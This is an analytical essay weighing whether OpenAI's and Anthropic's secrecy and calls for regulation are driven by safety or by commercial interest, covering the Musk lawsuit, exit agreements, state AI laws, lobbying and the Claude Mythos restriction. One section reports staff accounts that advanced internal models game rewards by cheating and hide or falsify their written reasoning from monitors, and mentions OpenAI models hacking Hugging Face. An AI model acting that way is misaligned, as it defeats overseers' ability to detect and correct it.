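The remark about recruitment supports the critics. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from it that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. Musk had written much the same about the launch announcement in December 2015: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." A lab that published to attract staff would stop once it could hire without publishing, no matter how safe its work was.

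"Mostly" is too strong, because Sutskever was answering a question about danger and mentioned hiring in passing. But the public heard much less about hiring than about danger. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away was best for the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately, and he did not mention recruitment. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email that March, days after Musk sued, to show that Musk had accepted the move away from openness. In the text of the post, OpenAI quoted the email only up to the bracket about recruitment. It released the full email with the post, so it was not hiding the remark, but both times it left the self-interested reason out of the wording most people would read.

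The email can't show why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret seven years later. Sutskever told reporters in 2023 that competition was the more important reason at the time. He may have sincerely feared misuse in both years, but that fear may have had little to do with the decision.

### What else the lawsuit revealed about secrecy

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves, so most of the evidence concerned money and control, though a few documents are relevant to openness.

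Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI work at Tesla, emailed Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google. He argued that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever. Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which included the prediction that the company would publish less for safety reasons. OpenAI's leaders had therefore received a competitive argument for secrecy before they gave the public a safety argument. The emails don't show that Karpathy's point persuaded them, and Sutskever had made the safety argument two years earlier.

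By 2022 OpenAI was considering openness as a way to hold back competitors. On 1 October Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a start-up known for its free image generator, or anyone else did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Altman wrote that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new projects to raise money.

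When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the risk of misuse as one of three reasons for not releasing the weights. The passage from 2022 does not mention misuse. Two years of experience may have convinced Altman that such a model was fairly harmless, which would be a sincere reason to change course. But his stated reasons for releasing it were competitive, so openness, like secrecy, is weak evidence of a company's motives.

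*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes text messages from the same year. Sutskever complained that OpenAI's open-source plans were not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to put OpenAI's technology in as many hands as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she said that rushing out a model at any cost because Stability was about to release one was "not in line at all with my motivations". Both executives wanted to release something, but they disagreed about why.

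Brockman's diary is closer to something written only for himself. In it he asked, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" When Musk's lawyers questioned him, he said that his main motive was OpenAI's mission and that the money was secondary, though it "definitely mattered". The diary is strong evidence that he wanted to be rich but weak evidence about secrecy, because he was thinking about whether to create a for-profit company, not what to publish.

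Musk's lawyers also used a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he could not imagine that OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott did not work at OpenAI. He knew about its commercial plans because it was pitching them to Microsoft, but he was guessing about what its donors knew and wanted. GeekWire reports that he testified in May 2026 that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue its commercial plans, and that he had not known whether it was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which a colleague told him that OpenAI was sharing its work openly. Scott may have forgotten it after eight years, which is one reason to trust the old email over his testimony.

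The court never decided what had motivated OpenAI's leaders, so its ruling is no reason to think better or worse of the company's motives. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

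### What staff said about unreleased models

Six months after the trial, on 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, but some of them worked outside the two companies, so that number is not a count of worried employees.

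The sources gave technical reasons for their fear. Training by trial and reward makes models better at cheating when cheating earns a higher score. Developers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

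Other evidence makes it easier to believe that this fear was real. An anonymous source had already told Axios in August that OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face had changed how the labs thought about building larger models safely. A researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Fortune (2026) under his own name that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

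The three accounts are not fully independent, since two come from the same outlet and may share sources. Worried employees are also more likely than others to call a reporter. Staff can gain from describing their employer's models as frighteningly powerful, especially at Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public five days before Mills's report. But employees who wanted to raise the share price would be unlikely to say that the company could not control its product.

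Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both companies replied that safety could slow them down. Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed pre-training, the first long stage of building a model, to allow for more security. The delay is the most useful part of either reply because it is an action Anthropic says it took. To judge how much Anthropic gave up, outsiders would need to know which model was delayed and for how long.

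These accounts are good evidence that many staff believe the danger is real, but their fears about what executives will do don't show what executives have done. Researchers who test a model may never attend the meeting where executives decide whether to sell it. An executive might keep the model in-house to gain a research advantage, and staff might support that decision because they are afraid of the model. Even Marks, a critic who had resigned, thought companies kept building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors, as well as commercial pressure.

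OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra that September, so its executives sometimes hold a model back. Records of a disagreement inside a company would be better evidence. If safety staff had advised against releasing a profitable model, outsiders would learn much more from minutes showing whether executives released it anyway or gave up the sales than from another two dozen frightened sources.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

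In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

The wish to protect its reputation and avoid embarrassment explains OpenAI's ban on criticism by former employees much better than fear of misuse. Fear of misuse can't explain the ban because employees already had a duty to keep technical secrets, so it mainly added opinions and facts that were harmless to publish. Knowing that a former employee thinks OpenAI is careless doesn't help a criminal. OpenAI did not defend the ban as a safety measure, so it was not using safety as a pretext.

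Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to cancel people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that included the threat and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares, removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the ban unless it also bound OpenAI. It made these changes under public pressure, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

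Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Agreements that restrict former staff from criticising a company make their silence weaker evidence that it is careful about safety. Suppose ten people leave a company, all free to speak and each deciding independently whether to complain in public. Each has a 30% chance of complaining if the company is careless about safety and a 5% chance if it is careful. The probability that none complains is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, at the careless company and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, at the careful one, so silence favours the careful explanation by about 21 to 1. If an agreement prevents nine out of ten complaints, the chances of complaining fall to 3% and 0.5%. The probability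 of silence is then about 74% at the careless company and 95% at the careful one, and the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. The silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 was therefore weak evidence that the company was careful.

Releasing people from a promise does not remove every risk of speaking. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, current employees had reason to insist on anonymity.

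### How to weigh a leak or a witness

The date of a statement matters because the relevant interest is the one its author had at the time. According to Heath, Sutskever had earned OpenAI shares worth $4 billion by November 2023. Those shares are a reason for caution about his later testimony, but not about an email he wrote in January 2016.

It also helps to find out who the author was trying to persuade and who released the record, and to read the whole thread. Early public copies of the 2016 exchange blacked out Hassabis's name. With the name restored, readers can see that Sutskever was responding to a competitor's criticism, not setting out a policy he had worked on for weeks.

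What a speaker gains from being believed also matters. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for suggesting that a race to build very powerful AI would be unsafe. Under cross-examination, he said that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). That stake gives him a reason to make Musk look reckless. Accounts from former employees with a grievance call for the same caution, while people who admit facts that hurt their own side are more believable.

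A staff member's account is more credible when independent evidence supports it. Achiam said that colleagues gave him a trophy for standing up to Musk, and that it came from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei has no commercial reason to help OpenAI, so his confirmation would be stronger evidence than another OpenAI employee's.

Tasha McCauley's testimony shows why documents help. She was one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, so she had a reason to justify the decision. She testified that Altman had falsely claimed that the legal department said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review, and that the board had seen screenshots "to that effect". Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and attributed the episode that led to his firing to misunderstandings. The screenshots could settle what he had told people about the review. Anyone trying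 to learn whether he wanted to avoid it for commercial reasons would also need to know what a delay would have cost OpenAI and whether he knew that the review was required.

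## The charge that safety talk shuts out competitors

A company can hold rivals back by persuading the government to pass a rule those rivals will struggle to follow. Critics say much of the labs' talk about danger has this purpose, including announcements that a model is too dangerous to release. If the critics are right, keeping something secret has some commercial value even when nobody would buy it, because the secrecy helps frighten lawmakers.

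### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help an industry by giving it money, keeping out new companies, or suppressing a substitute, as butter producers wanted governments to do with margarine. Established companies often prefer keeping out newcomers to receiving a subsidy, because newcomers would take a share of the subsidy. Economists call it regulatory capture when a rule or agency ends up serving the industry it was supposed to control.

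In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how laws that enrich particular producers can win support, even though voters would not knowingly back them for that purpose. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the ban, and the two groups never had to meet. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI, casting people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists and executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers.

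The charge is most convincing when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Tests, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of its budget. Lawmakers also depend on the frontier labs for information, because the labs keep most of the evidence about their models secret. A lab will naturally propose the tests it already runs and warn about the dangers it already studies. Even if each proposal is sincere, the resulting law could be too expensive for most newcomers to follow.

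### Who makes the charge

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, telling a worried US senator that people were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

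The previous month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had written that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

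*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He added that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks then compared a possible AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

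The people making this charge have commercial interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are investors, and in 2023 LeCun's employer was giving its models away, so limits on doing so would have hurt it. President Trump has argued nearly the opposite. In September 2026 he asked why AI leaders wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Strict rules could protect the leading labs or ruin them, depending on the terms.

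### Open-weight models as the substitute

Open-weight models are a substitute in Stigler's sense, because businesses can run them instead of buying access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies warning policymakers in July 2026 about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Amodei argued that once weights are public, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Sacks and other critics answered that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

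OpenAI, which has its own open-weight models, said it supported openness within a national framework but did not explain how that would work. It also warned about distillation, which US trade officials were calling theft by Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that American researchers would lose access to Chinese models, which they can study and modify more freely than closed ones.

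Amodei's technical point is right, and it also suits a company that sells closed models, so the rule a company proposes is better evidence of its motive than the warning. A rule designed for safety would test what a model can do after somebody removes its safeguards, and let the developer publish the weights if the result was acceptable. A rule that restricted open models whether or not they were dangerous would look designed to protect sales. So would one that singled out distilled models, because an equally capable model trained from scratch could do the same harm.

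One item in Anthropic's proposals supports the critics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that companies developing advanced models must have strong security to protect their weights. A company can't both protect its weights and publish them, so if taken literally, this requirement would forbid advanced open-weight models even if they passed every test. In August he said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. If Anthropic backed a bill with a clear route for publishing weights, that would be good evidence that he meant it.

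OpenAI's argument has a similar weakness. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said people would need "really superior models" to fend off attacks by open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He may be right, but OpenAI would profit from that need because it sells such models.

### Four questions about a rule

The following questions help to separate a wish for safety from a wish for a moat.

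- Does the rule cost its backer more than it costs smaller rivals?
- Does the company support duties to disclose its own secrets?
- Does it still support the rule when the rule binds it?
- Does its lobbying match its speeches?

If a company already publishes its safety plans, a law requiring every company to do so adds almost nothing to its costs and burdens only those that don't. A company might support such a law to shut out competitors, but a careful company might also support it for fear that careless rivals would undercut it. Telling these motives apart requires knowing which rivals the law burdens. If they are large companies with dangerous models, safety explains the support well, but if they are small companies with harmless ones, the aim is more likely to shut out competitors.

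Disclosure duties are a useful test of a company's motives because they can help competitors. A company seeking protection from competition would probably resist publishing anything that rivals could copy, while one worried about safety would accept at least the duties that don't help criminals.

A company's continued support for a rule reveals the most about its motives after the rule has become expensive to follow. If a company praises a law while complying is cheap but later objects, the reason may be that it never expected the law to affect it, not that it changed its mind.

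Lobbying can also mislead. If a company calls for regulation in public and works against it in private, its public statements were probably insincere. If it supports the regulation in private too, that proves only that it wants the rule, because a company trying to shut out competitors would lobby just as hard as one afraid of the technology.

### SB 53 and its size threshold

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A committee of the California State Assembly had added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier version to avoid overburdening start-ups.

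Suppose that complying costs $10 million a year regardless of size. That figure is invented, and so are the two smaller companies below.

| Annual revenue | Must follow the rules for large developers | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion, Anthropic's reported rate in August 2026 | Yes | 0.015% |
| $600 million | Yes | 1.7% |
| $400 million | No | None |

The threshold protects the smallest company, but the middle one still pays about a hundred times Anthropic's share. The barrier therefore shifts to medium-sized companies instead of disappearing. However, the middle company pays this only if it has also trained a model above the computing threshold, which takes a great deal of money. Chips are a much bigger barrier to entering this market than $10 million of paperwork.

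Developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties if they train models that large. They must publish some information about each new model and report critical incidents. But they are exempt from enough of SB 53 that the law does little to protect established companies from start-ups.

### Anthropic's positions

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required safety testing of some models before release. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if amended. It wanted the state to penalise companies after harm occurred rather than enforce rules beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency. The next month it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway to what it had suggested, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

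Anthropic helped to weaken the bill, which counts against the moat theory, because a company hoping to burden its rivals would have had little reason to ask for lighter rules. It also means that Anthropic did not accept every safety rule proposed to it. Amodei later said that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have missed them and created pointless work, but a company that just disliked regulation could have given the same reason.

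After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law, and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. A company trying to shut out competitors would prefer no exemptions, though it might accept them to get a law passed. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 required, so it had to change little to comply. Lawmakers had also just removed a requirement for outside audits after technology companies objected, according to *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*. The endorsement is therefore modest evidence of sincerity.

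Anthropic has since supported more expensive rules. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports on the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the law. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would make outside testing mandatory for models above a computing threshold and let the government block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call this a way to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

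The power to block releases would put Anthropic's most profitable products at risk, and the US government restricted two of its new models that same month. Amodei was still calling for regulation in September. This is better evidence of sincerity than supporting SB 53, because by then he knew officials might use such powers against his company. But Anthropic might still expect to pass the tests more easily than a newcomer.

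Anthropic has offered less on disclosure. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to publish a compliance plan for SB 53. The company said the law stopped developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. But Amodei's proposed testing and security rules would not make Anthropic publish its training methods or data, which are its most valuable secrets. Some of that secrecy may be sensible, since publishing the methods would help reckless developers as well as careful ones.

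### OpenAI's positions

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their planned AI law, arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. Two years after his first testimony, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's early public statements matched its lobbying poorly. This doesn't fit the theory that it wanted regulation to shut out competitors, because a company that wanted a licensing system to protect it would have kept asking for one.

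OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. Nidumolu reports that the company wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the bill would create legal uncertainty. The bill's supporters doubted OpenAI's warning that companies would leave California. According to a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so companies could not have avoided it by moving away.

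While SB 53 was before lawmakers, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI, one such agency. Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers. OpenAI explained in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

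OpenAI was therefore asking for lighter duties for itself and none for start-ups. This would make it easier for start-ups to compete with OpenAI, and an ordinary wish to avoid regulation explains the request well. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and has since backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

On 21 August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the new monitoring would be a competitive barrier against smaller developers. OpenAI said its own safeguards had come at "great cost" to its research. Because it already had those safeguards, it would lose less from such a law than a rival without them. But the revenue threshold would still protect small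 companies unless lawmakers lowered it. Kimura accepted that the rules might be necessary as well as useful to OpenAI.

The timing of OpenAI's request gives more reason for doubt, because it came in the last days of the legislative session, when the changes might not have passed in time. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's conduct over the bill, welcomed the proposal but found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Forkast reports that OpenAI later backed more California bills in September and expanded its state policy team, so the request was not isolated.

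OpenAI is still selective about which regulations it supports. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that left out the six-monthly tests and lawsuits that Anthropic had accepted. In December 2025 it urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)). That information would be of little use to criminals but would help copyright holders sue. OpenAI did not claim that safety required this secrecy, so the episode is evidence that it acted from self-interest, but not that it used safety as a pretext.

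### Federal proposals

OpenAI prefers a single national standard. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane (2026) warned against a "patchwork" of state laws. He supported independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, wanted CAISI to lead the testing of advanced models, and praised draft federal legislation from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. By late August he wanted mandatory national standards with a way to pause development.

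A single standard would also help small companies, which can't afford lawyers in fifty states. The question is how strict it would be. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Both companies have called for binding rules in general terms. It would be much stronger evidence that they meant it if they endorsed a particular bill that could stop their next launch, then lobbied against attempts to weaken it.

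### Lobbying and political money

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, and in 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. The reports list the bills and issues lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so the companies' letters are more useful for judging their aims.

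Election spending shows more clearly what donors want. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donation is evidence about one of OpenAI's leaders, not about company policy. It is still awkward for OpenAI, which asks for more regulation.

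Meta put $20 million into its own California group to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Meta and Google had both objected to SB 1047, and Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company xAI. But xAI later sued California over a different law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it would expose the company's trade secrets.

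Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for his June proposals. This funding makes it unlikely that Anthropic's calls for regulation are empty. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would also pay to promote it.

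The AI industry has spent much of its political money on preventing regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large AI companies as a group want safety laws to protect them from competitors. The charge is more plausible against Anthropic, which has asked for such laws most consistently, than against Google, Meta or OpenAI in 2025.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day, and the whole exchange took nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

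Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

This is an allegation, not a finding. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed with one another. Public statements on the same day might be evidence of an agreement, but rivals can also respond to the same essay independently. Even if a court found an agreement, that would not settle the companies' motives, since antitrust law can forbid an agreement made for sincere reasons. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, although the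 society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

That ruling gives a company with sincere fears a good reason to seek legal protection before discussing a slowdown with rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving people confidence in its safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. The two positions are compatible because a company can let in evaluators without a rival's consent, while a promise to slow down only if others do is an agreement between competitors.

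Critics distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

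Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A slowdown could preserve that lead. But if Anthropic's models were speeding up its research, as METR found, its lead might have grown faster without a slowdown. Whether the proposal favoured Anthropic therefore depends on whether its rivals were catching up.

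The terms of an antitrust waiver would be more revealing. Companies worried about safety could limit their discussions to test results, limits on training and how to check compliance, while those that wanted to limit competition would need to discuss prices, customers and release dates, preferably in private. Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the conversations. If safety was their purpose, Anthropic and the other companies would lose little by letting an antitrust official attend and publishing what they agreed.

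### When a self-serving rule is still right

A rule can benefit its backer and also protect the public. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in 1986, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits were a good idea anyway, and DuPont's profit was no reason for people who cared only about the ozone layer to oppose them.

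Kahn similarly argues that food safety rules are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model. A small extra burden might matter more in a market with few competitors, but the harm from leaving one of them unregulated would matter more too.

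Lawmakers can also reduce the benefit to large companies while keeping the protection. They could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or have a public agency test small developers' models for free. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to fit a clearly stated policy goal and adjusting them as the technology changes. If the goal is to prevent catastrophic misuse, revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a small company might build a very harmful model. A lab that argued for lowering the revenue threshold might therefore have a good safety reason, but it would also be asking lawmakers to burden its smaller competitors. Its case would be stronger if it offered to pay for those competitors' tests.

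## A worked case: the restriction of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Two months later it put a filtered successor on general sale. Critics have proposed three other reasons for the delay, and enough information is now public to compare them with the reason Anthropic gave.

### From April to October

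Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model through a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

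Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that a few unauthorised users from a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement. Within ten days the US Treasury, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and British financial regulators were asking for access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei heads to the White House* (2026). At the end of April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, but the White House objected.

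On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

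Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In October Anthropic opened a larger, three-tier access programme that lets approved security professionals use its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters.

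### Four explanations

Anthropic said that criminals or hostile states could use a model like Claude Mythos to attack hospitals, banks and power grids. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted defenders to fix as many software flaws as possible before then. It said it would release such models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

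**A shortage of chips.** Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Anthropic could barely serve its existing models. A chip running Mythos for one customer is unavailable to another, and subscribers on flat-fee plans would have used Mythos heavily without paying more. OpenAI made the same suggestion in a memo to its investors that week. But Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the memo cited Thompson, so OpenAI's claim is not independent evidence. OpenAI also used the memo to promote its larger supply of computing power.

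Thompson argued that the restriction also protects Anthropic's sales. If only a limited number of companies able to pay well can use a model, rivals will find it harder to distil, and Anthropic can keep charging high prices. He added that if free models stay weak, fewer businesses will want chips to run them, so Anthropic can get those chips more cheaply.

**Publicity.** In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, described the episode as "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the announcement, that the world had not ended, and that the company then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model anyway. He sees the same routine in the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, which some of Anthropic's founders had worked on.

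More than one of these explanations can be true. Thompson himself supported using Mythos to fix flaws, and thought that if this model wasn't a major threat, a later one would be. So in the comparison below, each explanation means that the reason it gives mattered most, and that without that reason Anthropic would probably have put the model on general sale in April.

### What each explanation predicts

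| | Danger | Chip shortage | Copying and sales | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets access** | Defenders, including poor ones | A few users, probably those who pay most | Rich customers who won't copy the model | Famous names |
| **Price** | Subsidised for defenders | High enough to limit demand | High | No clear prediction |
| **Wide release** | When safeguards work | When chips arrive | When defences against copying work | Soon after attention peaks |
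| **Independent tests** | Unusual hacking ability | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Weaker than advertised |
| **Software flaws** | Many serious ones, fixed before anyone publishes details | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Few, or trivial |
| **New computing deals** | Little effect | Release follows them | Little effect | Little effect |
| **Safeguards at release** | Strict ones against hacking | No need for new ones | Strict ones against copying | Light ones |

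### Access and price

Danger explains the choice of partners best, though not by a wide margin. Volunteers who maintain free software are poor customers, but the Linux kernel alone runs on most of the world's servers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the model processed as input and $125 for every million it generated. At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion generated tokens. A company that was mainly short of chips would more likely have sold that capacity, and it could have controlled demand by price alone, without asking customers what they wanted the model for.

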